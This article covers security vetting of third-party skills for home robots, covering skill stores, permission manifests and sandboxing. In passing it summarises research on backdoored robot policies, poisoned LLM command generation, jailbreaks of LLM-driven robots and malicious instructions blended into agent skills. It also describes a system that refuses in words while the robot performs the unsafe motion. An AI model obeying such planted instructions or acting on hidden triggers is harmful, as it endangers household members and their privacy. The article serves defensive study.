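# Security and vetting of third-party skills on general-purpose robots

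## What a robot skill is, who distributes it and what can go wrong

A general-purpose robot is a robot sold without a single fixed job, such as a humanoid, a four-legged walker, or a pair of arms on a wheeled base. It has cameras, a network connection and enough computing power to run new software. A skill is an add-on behaviour for such a robot, written by someone other than the robot's maker and installed by the owner after the sale. Owners get skills from online stores, which list them and deliver them to robots as app stores do for phones. Companies use different names for skills. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids, lists "actions", while the AI platform Hugging Face lists "apps". In each case, software or data from a third party controls a machine in the owner's home or workplace.

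Unitree opened a trial version of its store in December 2025, and by the end of November 2026 at least three other companies had opened one. Vetting is everything a store, robot maker or owner does to decide whether to list, install or keep a skill. Most of the methods come from systems that have run third-party software for longer, such as phones, voice assistants and smart homes.

The example throughout is an invented family that owns a 35 kg robot with two arms, cameras and a connection to the home Wi-Fi. The weight is realistic, since TechEBlog's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot App Store* lists Unitree's G1 humanoid at about 80 pounds (36 kg). The family has downloaded three skills from three developers it knows nothing about. "Clear the table" uses the arms to carry dishes to the kitchen. "Look in while away" streams the camera picture to the owner's phone, so it needs the camera and the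 network. "Take in deliveries" unlocks the front door and brings parcels inside, so it needs the door lock and the arms. A permission is a right such as using the camera or moving an arm below a set speed. All three skills request permissions that look reasonable for their jobs.

### From the request to the motors

Several layers of software turn a request into the movement of a robot's arm, and the harm a skill can do depends partly on which layers it replaces. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on foundation models. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in security research. Foundation models are large neural networks, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. *SoK* divides such a robot into seven components, five of which form a loop. The paper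 writes $s_t$ for the state of the surroundings at time $t$, $x_t$ for the robot's own state, $u$ for the owner's instruction and $o_{\le t}$ for everything the robot has perceived so far.

| Component | What it computes | During "clear the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | $o_t = \mathcal{P}(s_t)$ | turns the camera picture into plates, glasses and people at known positions |
| Planning | $p_t = \mathcal{G}(u, o_{\le t})$ | breaks the request into steps: lift the glass, carry it to the counter, come back |
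| Policy | $a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t)$ | produces the next small action, such as moving the hand 4 cm left and closing it |
| Kinematics control | $c_t = \mathcal{K}(a_t, x_t)$ | converts that action into joint movements the arm can physically make |
| Execution | $x_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(x_t, c_t)$ | drives the motors, which puts the robot in a new state |

The other two components are the middleware, which carries messages between the parts, and the outside infrastructure, which covers cloud services, remote tools and the supply chain that delivers software. Many robots use the open-source system ROS 2 as their middleware. Stores belong to the outside infrastructure. The host is the robot's own software, which starts, limits and stops skills.

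A skill plugs in by supplying one of these functions or by calling them from outside. If a "clear the table" skill supplies a new policy $\Pi$, the host's kinematics control still converts each action into joint movements, so the host can catch a bad action at that step. If a skill sends joint commands itself, they pass through much less of the host's software before they reach the motors. A skill that only supplies text to the planner is not automatically safer, because it can trigger anything the planner can call, even though it doesn't control the motors directly.

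Companies divide their robots' software in different ways. LimX, a robot maker that opened a skill store on 30 November 2026, uses three tiers, according to 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch. The top tier runs language and vision models on the robot and handles reasoning, memory and skill management. The middle tier turns that reasoning into action, and the bottom tier keeps the robot balanced. The owner may therefore never pick a skill by name. If the owner asks for a glass of water, the top tier selects whichever installed skill seems to fit.

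### Four kinds of skill

A skill from a store can be a recorded motion, a learned policy, an ordinary program or written instructions for a language model. A reviewer has to examine each of these differently.

Most of Unitree's catalogue consists of recorded motions. RoboStore's *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, a reseller's guide, defines an action as a packaged, predefined sequence of motion and logic. The robot performs a dance or a kick in much the same way whoever is standing in front of it, which is dangerous in a small living room. It also makes review comparatively easy, because an examiner can play the recording on a test robot and see most of what the skill will do.

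A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands, so its behaviour changes with the camera images. Owners can already train one at home with Hugging Face's free LeRobot software, and its guide *Unitree G1* covers training policies for the G1 robot that combine walking and handling objects. Reborn, which is building a store for robot control models, invites developers to submit and sell policies for grasping or fetching objects. Nobody can tell what a network will do in a given room by reading its millions of numbers, so a developer can hide a backdoor in it, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

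Gong and colleagues list eight studies in which researchers planted such hidden behaviour in the models that plan or control a robot's actions, and they rate all eight high for both effectiveness and stealth. They consider these attacks limited in practice because the attacker usually needs full access to the model and control over its training. That limit mostly disappears for a downloaded skill, because the developer who trained and uploaded the policy had both.

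A "dance" in a skill store may be a trained policy rather than a recorded motion. 快科技's *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026) reports that a volunteer filmed a dance of ten-odd seconds shortly before LimX's launch event, and the company's tools needed five to seven minutes to extract the motion and train a robot to perform it. LimX's founder, Zhang Wei, told the audience that such training used to take two weeks. Watching such a dance once in an empty hall doesn't show a reviewer how the robot will react when someone bumps into it.

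Skills that are ordinary programs are the most like phone apps. The apps for Reachy Mini, Hugging Face's small desktop robot with a movable head and antennas, are Python programs. A reviewer can read a program's source code, which isn't possible with a neural network, but a program can also open network connections, fetch new code after the review, or change its behavior later.

The fourth kind of skill is text, which a language model on the robot reads as the developer's instructions and acts on. The nearest example in today's stores is OM1, the operating system from the software company OpenMind, which lets developers define models, behaviours and task logic in configuration files. Hugging Face's Reachy Mini code also includes a folder of written guides named "skills", but these are for AI coding agents to follow when they build an app.

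Text is easy to review in that anyone can read it, but the words do not determine how the robot moves. Gong and colleagues cite work in which small, plausible edits to a task instruction changed the sequence of actions that a robot's model produced. They also cite work in which a system refused a request in words while the robot carried out the unsafe movement. Reading the text, or even chatting with the model, therefore does not test the robot's movements.

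Many useful skills will combine these kinds. A skill for taking in deliveries would plausibly need a program to operate the lock, a policy to grip parcels of unknown shape and written guidance on what to tell the courier.

### The stores in late 2026

Unitree announced its store on 13 December 2025 as a public trial. Users could upload trained models of dances, martial arts or working movements and install other people's with one click, according to EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025), a page from the company's home city. The same page says that another robot maker, AgiBot, released a free no-code platform for robot motions in October 2025. *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing* (Liao, 2025) lists three actions at the start: Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee. The store also had a section where users could exchange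 training data from real robots. TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store* called it mostly a repository of models or routines for tasks and movements, with far less variety than a phone app store.

eWeek's *Unitree Launches the World's First Robot App Store* (2025) gives a much larger figure of 237 applications, from more than 1,200 developers, with 38% of the software in logistics and warehousing and 29% in manufacturing. It also describes most of the apps as entertainment, which does not fit those percentages, and other reports from that week found three actions. The 237 is probably not the number of apps an owner could install.

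Unitree fully opened the store on 7 May 2026 under the name UniStore. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* mentions dancing, boxing and striding among the offerings and the G1 as the only compatible robot. PulseAugur's *Unitree launches UniStore, the first app store for humanoid robot motion packages* counts 24 motion apps. This article is an automatic summary of a single news report, so the number is somewhat uncertain, though it fits the other evidence better than 237 does. Unitree made part of the catalogue itself, and no published count separates its work from that of third parties.

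Unitree has publicly explained how developers submit skills but has said little about review. RoboStore's outline of the developer manual covers package structure, creating and uploading an action, and version management, but has no entry on who examines a submission or what would get one rejected. humanoid.guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills* notes that the Digitimes report it relied on contained nothing about review procedures or simulation requirements.

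OpenMind opened its store in January 2026 and, unusually, does not depend on one maker's robot. Robotics and Automation News reported that at launch the store supported machines from ten manufacturers and offered five applications, all built by OpenMind's own team, for autonomous movement, social interaction and privacy. Ubtech, Agibot, Fourier and LimX were among the launch partners, who agreed to help define shared interfaces and standards. More than 1,000 developers were already involved with the platform. The founder, Jan Liphardt, expects thousands of apps, for uses ranging from nursing to home safety. OpenMind did not explain in its announcement who would check apps from outside developers.

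Checking skills matters more in a store like this, because a movement that is harmless on a knee-high robot dog may be dangerous on an adult-sized humanoid, and a test on one robot does not show that the movement is safe on the other nine makers' machines. Liu (2026), in *General-purpose pop-up robot store opens in New York, featuring Chinese makers*, reports Liphardt as saying that future development will depend increasingly on safety standards, insurance and regulation rather than on hardware alone.

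Reachy Mini, the smallest robot of the group, has the largest catalogue. Hugging Face formally launched the robot's app store on 6 May 2026 with around 200 apps, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026). The robot cost between $299 and $449, and about 10,000 were with customers or on their way. The apps included cooking assistants, baby-monitor-style apps and a tracker that watches people at work and alerts them when they get distracted. Anyone can add an app. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, built an office receptionist app in under two hours, and the company offers an AI agent that writes apps for people who cannot program.

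Hugging Face is also the most open about how an app gets listed. According to its guide *Building & Publishing Apps*, the developer logs in, publishes the code and includes in its description file a particular tag that makes the app appear in the store. A command-line tool checks that the package has the right structure, entry points and metadata. The guide describes no human review or test of the app's behaviour before other owners can install it with one click. For a robot that can do little more than turn its head, this may be defensible as far as injuries go, but it is harder to defend on privacy grounds when the robot has a camera and a microphone near a cot.

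The newest store is LimX's. On stage in Shenzhen, a full-size humanoid named Oli could not hand over a bottle of water until it received the skill, and then did so without remote control. 金融界's *让飞轮转起来！逐际动力LIMX DAY 2026发布技能商城、技能工坊与X-World生态基金* (2026) puts the time from purchase to working skill at about a minute. The company describes skills as reusable units that customers can trade, and users can upload as well as download them. Of the four stores, only LimX's has launch coverage that mentions a check before sale. 快科技 reports that a skill goes on sale once it has been developed and has passed verification. LimX has not said what it verifies, on which robot or against what limits, so verification could mean anything from a test that the skill picks up the bottle to a full safety assessment. The store can send one skill to many robots, which saves work but also means that one bad skill reaches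 them all.

Coverage of these stores, from the December 2025 trial to the LimX launch, contains no report of a skill that injured anyone, stole data or turned out to be malicious. This is weak evidence that skills are safe, because the stores are at most a year old and most have tiny catalogues. None of the launch reports describes a way for owners to report incidents or learn of them. Gong and colleagues write that investigators often lack the update histories, logs and records of origin needed to trace a failure to one component. A few incidents could therefore have happened without anyone connecting them to a skill.

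### Who could cause harm

Four sorts of people could do harm through a skill, and a check that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

Security research mostly focuses on the malicious developer, who writes a skill in order to misuse it and makes it do its advertised job well enough that nobody looks further. Laboratory work shows that parts of this are feasible on robots. In one study that Gong and colleagues review, a poisoned vision module gave a robot a hidden response to a physical object, but the robot performed normally when the object was absent. In a study by Xie and colleagues, a small add-on to a language model corrupted the structured commands that the model issued to a ROS 2 robot. Poisoning those commands worked more reliably than poisoning the model's plain-language reasoning.

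Xie and colleagues also tried a defence in which a second language model compares each command with the user's request. It reduced command substitution but added a substantial delay. This is the only defence that Gong and colleagues describe under supply-chain verification. They found that research on models and on robots' internal software had grown faster than research on the surrounding services and supply chain, which include skill stores.

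At present, careless developers are probably a more common problem than malicious ones. The stores actively court people with no training in robotics, and tools that can produce an app in an afternoon do not test it thoroughly. Carelessness with learned policies can be hard to see. Gong and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which a video game agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored it. A "clear the table" policy that never encountered a toddler's hand on the table in training could likewise look competent while failing. Screening the developer's identity or searching the package for hostile code would not reveal this kind of fault, because it involves no hostile intent or code.

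An attacker who hijacks an honest developer's account can publish in the developer's name. Hugging Face's guide has developers publish changes using an account token with write permission, so a thief who obtains the token can publish too. Unitree's developers upload new versions of their actions through their accounts. A store's careful review of "look in while away" in March does little good if nobody reviews the version that arrives in June. Package channels carry risks too. Sakib and colleagues, whom Gong and colleagues cite, showed that a tampered installation package for the ROS 2 security tools could leak a robot's credentials. An attacker could then send false control or sensor messages that the robot would accept as genuine.

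Owners can also misuse a skill that has nothing wrong with it. A "look in while away" skill lets its owner watch a lodger, a partner or a carer who never agreed to it. Owners can also get a robot to do what its maker tried to prevent. Robey and colleagues, whose paper is also among the 96, used carefully worded requests to get language-model-controlled robots, including Unitree's four-legged Go2, to perform harmful actions. Vetting the skill doesn't help in these cases because the skill works as its author intended, so the limits have to come from the host or the law.

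### What is at stake, and why a phone is a poor guide

The obvious risk is injury. A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass is 60 cm above the floor releases about 200 joules if it topples (35 × 9.8 × 0.6), about as much as a 2 kg weight that has fallen ten metres. Only part of that energy would reach a person in the way, but that could be enough to injure a small child. The robot's arms can also hurt people, especially when holding a pan or a knife. The same movements can damage property, and a skill can also put property at risk without breaking anything, for example if "take in deliveries" leaves the front door unlocked.

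Privacy is at risk even without a camera. Gong and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used a robot vacuum cleaner's laser distance sensor as a microphone, recovering spoken digits from tiny vibrations in nearby objects. An owner who lets a skill use the distance sensor to avoid furniture would not expect it to be able to pick up speech. Other researchers used only the size and timing of a robot vacuum's encrypted network traffic to work out when it was cleaning, and from that the household's routine. The "Look in while away" skill would send its heaviest traffic when the house is empty, which could reveal that nobody is home.

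Of the things a skill can put at risk, owners are least likely to think of their home network. A skill that can use the network may reach whatever else is connected to it. Some robots can also be reached from outside. DeMarinis and colleagues, as summarized by Gong and colleagues, found robots running the older ROS 1 middleware exposed on the public internet, often with no authentication, so strangers could read their sensors or send them commands. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that services on more recent robots, including those for Bluetooth set-up, remote updates and cloud connections, could expose sensitive information or turn a robot into a surveillance device.

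Unitree, LimX and Reborn all compare their stores to smartphone app stores. The comparison works for browsing and buying skills and for much of the software security, but not for physical movement. Closing a misbehaving phone app ends the problem, but a robot whose skill is stopped halfway through lifting a pot of soup is still holding the pot, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Reachy Mini's host returns the robot to its default position after an app exits, which is easy to arrange because the robot is a head that sits on a desk.

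Permissions also carry less information on a robot than on a phone. Access to a photo library means roughly the same thing in every household, but the danger of letting an arm move at half a metre per second depends on whether anyone is nearby, such as a child in a high chair. Reviewers can test a phone app on the same model of phone that customers own, but they cannot test a skill in each customer's kitchen. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Gong and colleagues criticise safeguards that step in only at the last moment, after the robot has sensed the scene and formed a plan, because a physical action may be irreversible and leaked sensor data cannot be recalled.

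Phone owners choose the apps whose risks they bear, but the three skills on the family's robot can also endanger people who did not choose them, such as a courier, a visiting grandchild or a neighbour in the stairwell. These people have no screen on which to refuse a permission.

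## Writing down what a skill may do

None of the family's three skills needs everything the robot can do. "Clear the table" doesn't need the door lock, and "look in while away" doesn't need to lift anything. Under the rule of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its job requires, and one with more is over-privileged. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in 1975, along with two others that matter as much on a robot: a system should check every access, and it should refuse whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. Least privilege helps even when the developer is honest, because it limits what can go wrong through a bug or a stolen account to what the skill was already allowed to do.

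To apply the rule, someone has to write the rights down. A manifest is the file in which a skill declares the permissions it asks for. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, put the check in symbols. They write about skills for software agents, which are packages of instructions and code that a language model loads to do a task on a computer. A skill $s$ may start only if

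$$\mathcal{T}_s \subseteq \mathcal{T}_{\text{permitted}}(x_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_s$ is the set of tools the skill declares, $x_t$ is the agent's whole situation at time $t$, and the right-hand side is the set of tools allowed in that situation. This dependence on the situation suits robots well, because the allowed set can shrink when a child walks into the kitchen. However, the formula does not address skills that use tools they haven't declared.

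A robot maker designing a permission system must make five decisions. For a skill that operates a family's door lock, it must decide whether one permission covers the lock or whether locking and unlocking need separate ones, and whether the family, the store or the maker grants them. It must also decide whether the robot asks at installation or when the first courier rings, and whether permission lasts for one delivery or until someone withdraws it. Finally, it must give the skill a sensible fallback if the family refuses.

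### What phones taught

Before installing an app, early versions of Android, Google's phone system, listed the permissions the app requested, and the owner could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes 134 permissions in three levels. "Normal" permissions could annoy the owner, for example by letting an app change the wallpaper, while "dangerous" ones could cost money or expose private data. The top level covered powers such as deleting other apps, and in practice only pre-installed software could hold these permissions, even if the owner wanted to grant them to another app. A robot needs a similar level for rights that no downloaded skill should get, such as switching off the balance controller.

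The researchers built a program, Stowaway, that worked out which Android functions an app called and which permissions those functions required, then compared those permissions with the ones the app requested. About a third of 940 apps requested more than they needed. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers also checked 40 apps by hand and found that 3 of the 42 permissions Stowaway had flagged as unnecessary were false alarms.

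Developers requested many of the unneeded permissions out of confusion. Google's documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, but the team's tests found 1,259 functions that required a permission. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already held the permission. Developers also had an incentive to request everything at the start, because Android didn't install an update automatically if the new version requested more permissions. A robot store will create the same incentive if it holds back such updates, though doing so is otherwise sensible.

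A year later, in *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether owners could use the lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory find and install apps on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that the warnings existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The researchers also asked the laboratory participants whether a particular app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, and overall the answers were no better than guesses.

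The wording was part of the trouble. Android listed the right to read the phone's status under the heading "Phone calls", and several people concluded that the app could listen to their calls. Others understood the wording but couldn't connect it to a danger. Hardly anyone could work out what an app was unable to do, because that requires knowing which permissions are missing from the list. Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings name the possible harm rather than the resource, that harmless permissions go unmentioned, and that the list be short enough to remember. They advised waiting until comprehension improved before letting owners approve permissions one by one.

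The warnings did help a few people. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had rejected an app over its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe doing so. The lower figure is more reliable because the interviewers asked for details.

Google changed the timing in 2015 with Android 6.0, and apps now ask for dangerous permissions while they are running, usually when they first need them. According to a consumer guide from Comparitech, the owner can refuse a permission, have the phone ask every time or change the answer later, and Google advises developers to keep their apps usable after a refusal. Asking during use gives the owner context that the old list lacked, but it also brings back the problem that had led Android's designers to ask only at installation. People who see many dialogs start pressing OK without reading.

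Refusing a permission halfway through a job has the same effect as stopping the skill. If a family denies the "clear the table" skill access to the kitchen after the robot has picked up the plates, the robot is left holding them in the hallway. The host should therefore ask for permission before the robot lifts anything, and each skill needs to declare how it will finish safely if permission is refused.

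### Platforms that grant too much

An Android developer who understood the permission system could request only the permissions an app needed. Developers often could not do this on SmartThings, Samsung's system for controlling locks, alarms and other household devices. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined the source code of 499 SmartThings apps and found two faults in the platform's design.

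The first was coarse permissions. The permission for a door lock covered both locking and unlocking, so an app that only locked the door at night could also open it. Coarse permissions gave over 55% of the apps rights they did not use. The other fault was that when an owner let an app use a device, the app received every capability of that device, whatever it had requested. An app that monitored a door lock's battery could therefore also unlock the door and set new entry codes. At least 42% of the apps held capabilities that they had neither requested nor used, and 68 apps already relied on unrequested capabilities for extra features.

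The researchers then showed 22 SmartThings users a battery-monitoring app. Twenty wanted it to monitor their door lock. Three realised that the app could send the door codes to a stranger, and all 22 said they would be upset if it did. The sample is tiny and nobody installed anything, but a larger study seems unlikely to find that owners are good at guessing rights the screen doesn't mention.

Fernandes and colleagues proposed grouping commands by risk instead of by function. For example, switching an oven on at a random time can start a fire, while switching it off spoils a meal. Among other platforms of the time, Apple's HomeKit gave an app access to all of a home's devices or to none. AllJoyn, an open framework backed by several electronics companies, allowed separate rules for each interface of a device but left the owner to set them up.

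SmartThings told SecurityWeek in 2016 that it had taken steps to fix the flaws, and it played down the risk. Samsung has since replaced the app platform the team examined, so the percentages are out of date. The design mistake is easy to repeat on a robot, where a permission to "use the arms" could cover both handing over a napkin and swinging a frying pan.

### What software-agent skills declare

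Skills for software agents resemble robot skills more closely than phone apps do, because they mix written instructions with code and come from open marketplaces. Most have no written statement of what they may do. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. Half contained evidence that the skill could run arbitrary commands on the computer, 31% that it could send data over the network, and 13% that it could reach passwords or other credentials.

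The format has a field that looks like a list of permissions but restricts nothing. A tool on the list runs without asking the user for confirmation, and every other tool stays available. The field also has no term for credentials. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 used the field. Of these, 59% understated what the skill could do, and 22% matched it. Some listings understated one right and overstated another.

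That explains why skill developers tend to declare too little, whereas Android developers asked for too much. A phone app could not use a permission it had not requested, so developers who were unsure asked for extra, but a skill developer who leaves something out loses nothing. Declaring more often doesn't fix this either. Developers filled in the field for 17.7% of listings on the marketplace ClawHub and 9.9% on its rival skillsmp, but 88% of ClawHub's declarations understated what the skill could do, compared with 31% on skillsmp. These figures depend on a language model's reading of each package, which the researchers had no independent answers to check against, and several of them work for the company that sells the scanner. Still, labelling errors could not account for the gap between 770 declarations and thousands of skills with capabilities to declare.

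Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built the enforcement that this field lacks. Their system follows a cycle of declaring, granting, checking and auditing:

1. The skill's manifest lists permissions. Each has an effect, which is *allow*, *confirm* (ask the user) or *deny*, and may have limits, such as access to one folder only.
2. When a session starts, SkillGuard combines the computer's default rules with the manifest and adds any approvals the user gives later. The user can answer a request with "allow once", "allow this session" or "deny", and a yes for the session keeps the original limits.
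3. Before each action, SkillGuard translates it into one of the listed permissions and compares it with what the skill holds. If the action is a command that runs a script, a small language model first reads the script to see which permissions it would need.
4. The same checkpoints can record what each skill did and under which rule. Pan and colleagues did not test this part.

The test used 50 skills and two tampered versions of each, one with an obvious malicious instruction and one with the instruction blended into the legitimate steps. Three coding agents ran them, each using a small model made by the agent's own developer.

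| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blended-in attacks that succeeded | 53 of 150 | 31 of 150 |
| Blunt attacks that succeeded | 55 of 150 | 27 of 150 |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 108 of 124 | 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard also used about 25% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. All eight lost tasks came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, probably because the manifests omitted something it needed for legitimate tasks. The researchers approved every declared request automatically, so an alert user might have stopped more attacks. But two of them wrote each manifest carefully after studying the clean version of the skill, which few developers will do.

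About half or more of the blended-in attacks that worked without SkillGuard still worked with it. In one, a skill with permission to send email forwarded the whole inbox to an outsider. In another, a document editor replaced politically sensitive words. Both used only permissions that the honest task required. Pan and colleagues suggest narrower limits, such as a list of allowed network addresses, which would help against some attacks like the email one. Limits on file access would not stop the document editor, because a harmful edit needs the same access as a legitimate one.

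### A vocabulary for a body

Pan and colleagues grouped their permissions under eight headings, from file storage to secrets, and tested the list on 1,260 real skills. It covered all but one of the 1,408 protected objects, such as files or web pages, that they found in the skills' instructions. None of those objects was a camera or a microphone. The hardware heading includes both, but it has no entry for an arm, a wheel or a room, so a robot store has to add its own terms, and nine would cover most household skills.

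| Term | What the manifest should state | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Which sensor, whether the skill gets raw data or only a result, and how long it keeps the data | "The path is clear" reveals much less than the laser signal behind it |
| Network | No access, named addresses only, or open access | A video skill needs the owner's phone, not the whole internet |
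| Objects | What the robot may hold, and what it must leave alone | A mug and a medicine bottle need nearly the same grip |
| Rooms | Where the robot may go, and which doors it may open | The kitchen, but not a lodger's bedroom |
| Nearness to people | The closest distance allowed, and what happens when someone steps inside it | Dusting a shelf and helping someone stand up cannot share a rule |
| Speed | A level for the arms and one for driving | Slow beside a table, faster in an empty garage |
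| Force | Levels for gripping and pushing, and the heaviest load | Enough for a plate, too little to force a drawer |
| Hours | The times at which the skill may run | No vacuuming at 3 a.m. |
| Supervision | Whether an adult must be in the room, in the home or reachable by phone | Cooking needs someone closer than folding towels does |

Several of these terms grant no permissions and only limit the others. The hours and the distance from people apply to every movement the skill makes. For speed and force, the manifest should name levels such as "slow" or "light", which the host converts into figures for its own arms. A developer who specified speed in metres per second would have to get the number right for every robot the store serves.

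Terms should be split according to risk. Unlocking the front door needs a separate permission from locking it, for the reason Fernandes and colleagues gave. Picking up a glass and putting it down can share one, because a robot allowed to pick up a glass must be able to put it down.

### The manifest for "clear the table"

The family's skill could have the following manifest, in an invented notation that borrows SkillGuard's three effects. The distance and weight are illustrative.

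```
skill      clear-the-table 1.0
default    deny

permissions
 1  camera              allow    while running; pictures stay on the robot
 2  host navigation     allow    dining room, hallway, kitchen
 3  arms                allow    speed: slow
 4  hold tableware      allow    grip: light; up to 1.5 kg
 5  hold sharp knives   confirm  one at a time; adult in the room
 6  hold other objects  deny

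conditions on lines 2 to 5
 7  people              arms pause if anyone comes within 1 m
 8  hours               07:00 to 22:00
 9  supervision         an adult in the home starts each run
10  on stop or refusal  host sets the item on the nearest clear surface

shown to the owner as "cannot"
11  network, microphone, door lock   deny
```

The default comes from Saltzer and Schroeder: if the developer forgot something, the skill fails to do it, and someone notices.

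The skill needs the camera (line 1) to find the dishes. It doesn't need to store or send pictures, so the permission ends with the run. Line 2 gives access to the host's navigation instead of the wheels. The skill sends the host a request to go to the kitchen, and the host drives there using its own map and sensors, much as an Android app can open the phone's camera app without holding the camera permission. The three rooms are the shortest route between table and sink. The skill also needs the arms (line 3), but only at the slowest speed because clearing dishes isn't urgent.

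Line 4 covers ordinary tableware. The weight limit lets the robot carry a few plates but excludes a full casserole dish, which could scald someone. Steak knives are often on the table after dinner but are dangerous to carry past a toddler, so line 5 has the robot ask an adult, who can approve all the knives for that meal at once. Line 6 matters because phones, hearing aids and pills also end up on tables, and a skill that clears everything it detects will eventually put one of them in the sink.

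Under line 7, the robot cannot clear plates while people are still sitting at the table. That would be useless in a restaurant, so a developer who wanted to serve restaurants should submit a separate version that lets the robot work closer to people, with stronger evidence that it is safe. Line 8 limits the hours so that the robot doesn't clatter at night or start while everyone is asleep. Line 9 stops a timer, a stranger on the internet or another skill from starting a run in an empty house. Line 10 makes the host deal with the plate in the hallway, because the skill itself may have failed.

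Line 11 is for the owner, since the host already denies everything unlisted. People in the 2012 study couldn't infer an app's limits from missing entries, so the manifest lists the three missing permissions that a family would most want to know about.

Suppose the developer also requests network access, to send the company pictures of failed grips so that the skill improves. A reviewer should refuse, because a skill should get only the permissions its job requires, and this one can bring the dishes to the kitchen without the network. The pictures would also show whoever is in the dining room and any letters lying on the table, and a skill with access to both the camera and the network could stream video of the room. The developer may well be honest and need the data. The host could save pictures of failed grips on the robot and let the owner look at each one before choosing whether to send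 it.

The reviewer should also compare the manifest with the package. Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or independent assessor derive a profile of a skill's capabilities from its files and tie it to the version inspected. That would work for program code but much less well for a learned policy, because nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will reach for a knife. For a learned policy, the host has to enforce the manifest as a limit, whatever the network outputs.

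Even with a perfect manifest, a skill can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. A skill that tips a full glass over a laptop uses only the arms and its permission to hold tableware, just as the email skill used only its permission to send email.

### How many questions an owner can answer

If the host asked about each of the manifest's five grants every time the robot cleared the table, twice a day, the family would answer 70 questions a week for a single skill. By the second week nobody would be reading them. Coarser permissions would mean fewer questions but would create the SmartThings problem, where approving one thing also approves several others.

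The fine detail should be kept but shown mainly to those who can use it. The host and the reviewer work from the full file. At installation, the owner sees a few sentences that focus on possible harm, as Felt and colleagues advised: "This skill carries dishes to the kitchen and may break some. It uses the camera while it works. It cannot go online, listen or open the front door." After that, asking the robot to clear the table counts as permission for that run. Researchers call this user-driven access control, and it works here because the request and the permission cover the same act. During an ordinary meal, the robot then needs to ask the owner only about knives.

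This arrangement makes the family depend on a reviewer it has never met. Publishing the full manifest would reduce that dependence a little, because a few careful readers can warn the rest. In the 2012 study, about a quarter of the laboratory participants had relied on reviews or news reports for information about permissions.

Some permissions should require approval every time. One is unlocking the front door for a courier, since a mistaken yes lets a stranger in and the family may be at work. The prompt has a clear context, and a household that gets two parcels a week will probably look at the camera picture before answering, but one that gets three a day will soon stop looking. For the busier household, the host could accept advance approval for a particular delivery at a particular hour and automatically refuse every other request to unlock the door.

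## Keeping a skill's software apart from the rest of the robot

A manifest has no effect unless the robot enforces it. The manifest for "Look in while away" may list only the camera and a connection to the owner's phone, but the host still has to stop the skill from reading the family's files, moving the arms or contacting other devices in the house. A system that confines a skill in this way is called a sandbox. Many robots run Linux, the operating system underneath Android, and Linux already includes most of the parts needed to build one.

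### Processes, accounts, containers and network rules

Each running program on Linux is a process with its own memory. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, prevents one process from reading or overwriting another's memory, so a crash in the "look in while away" skill doesn't also crash the balance controller. But a process has all the rights of the user account that started it. If the host starts every skill under the host's own account, every skill can open whatever the host can, including saved Wi-Fi passwords, the map of the home and other skills' data.

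Giving each skill its own account can block its access to devices it doesn't need. Linux represents cameras and motor controllers as files, so the host can let one account open the camera and no other device. Android separates phone apps in the same way. Ordinary file permissions don't restrict root, the administrator account, so a skill that runs as root has almost no limits.

A container gives a program a private set of files and, if the developer chooses, a private network. A skill cannot open the family's photos if its container doesn't include them. The host can also cap the memory and processor time that a container uses. This matters more on a robot than on a server, because a skill that uses too much of either could slow the software that keeps a two-legged machine upright. All containers on a computer share one kernel, so a flaw there can let a program escape its container. A virtual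 machine, which runs a complete second operating system, is harder to escape, but it uses more of a battery-powered computer's capacity and makes cameras and graphics chips awkward to share.

Network rules control which addresses a program may contact. For the camera skill, the host could allow one server that passes video to the owner's phone and block everything else in the home, including the family's laptop and the robot's own internal services. These rules don't restrict what the skill sends to an allowed address, so it can send the server pictures of the bedroom as easily as pictures of the hallway.

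Developers often undo these protections for convenience. ROS programs find one another over the network, and when a container can't find the rest of the robot, the quickest fix is to start it with access to the robot's whole network and all its devices. A store that advertises containers as a safety feature has to check what access each one gets when it starts.

### Handing a skill only what it needs

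With accounts and network rules, someone has to list in advance everything the host should forbid. Under the capability approach, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966, a program starts with no access and can use only what another program has handed to it. A capability is a reference to a resource combined with the right to use it in a certain way, and no program can forge one. For "look in while away", the host would open the camera and pass the skill only a video stream, so the skill could not open the camera itself. The host could make that stream low-resolution, limit it to the hallway and close it after ten minutes.

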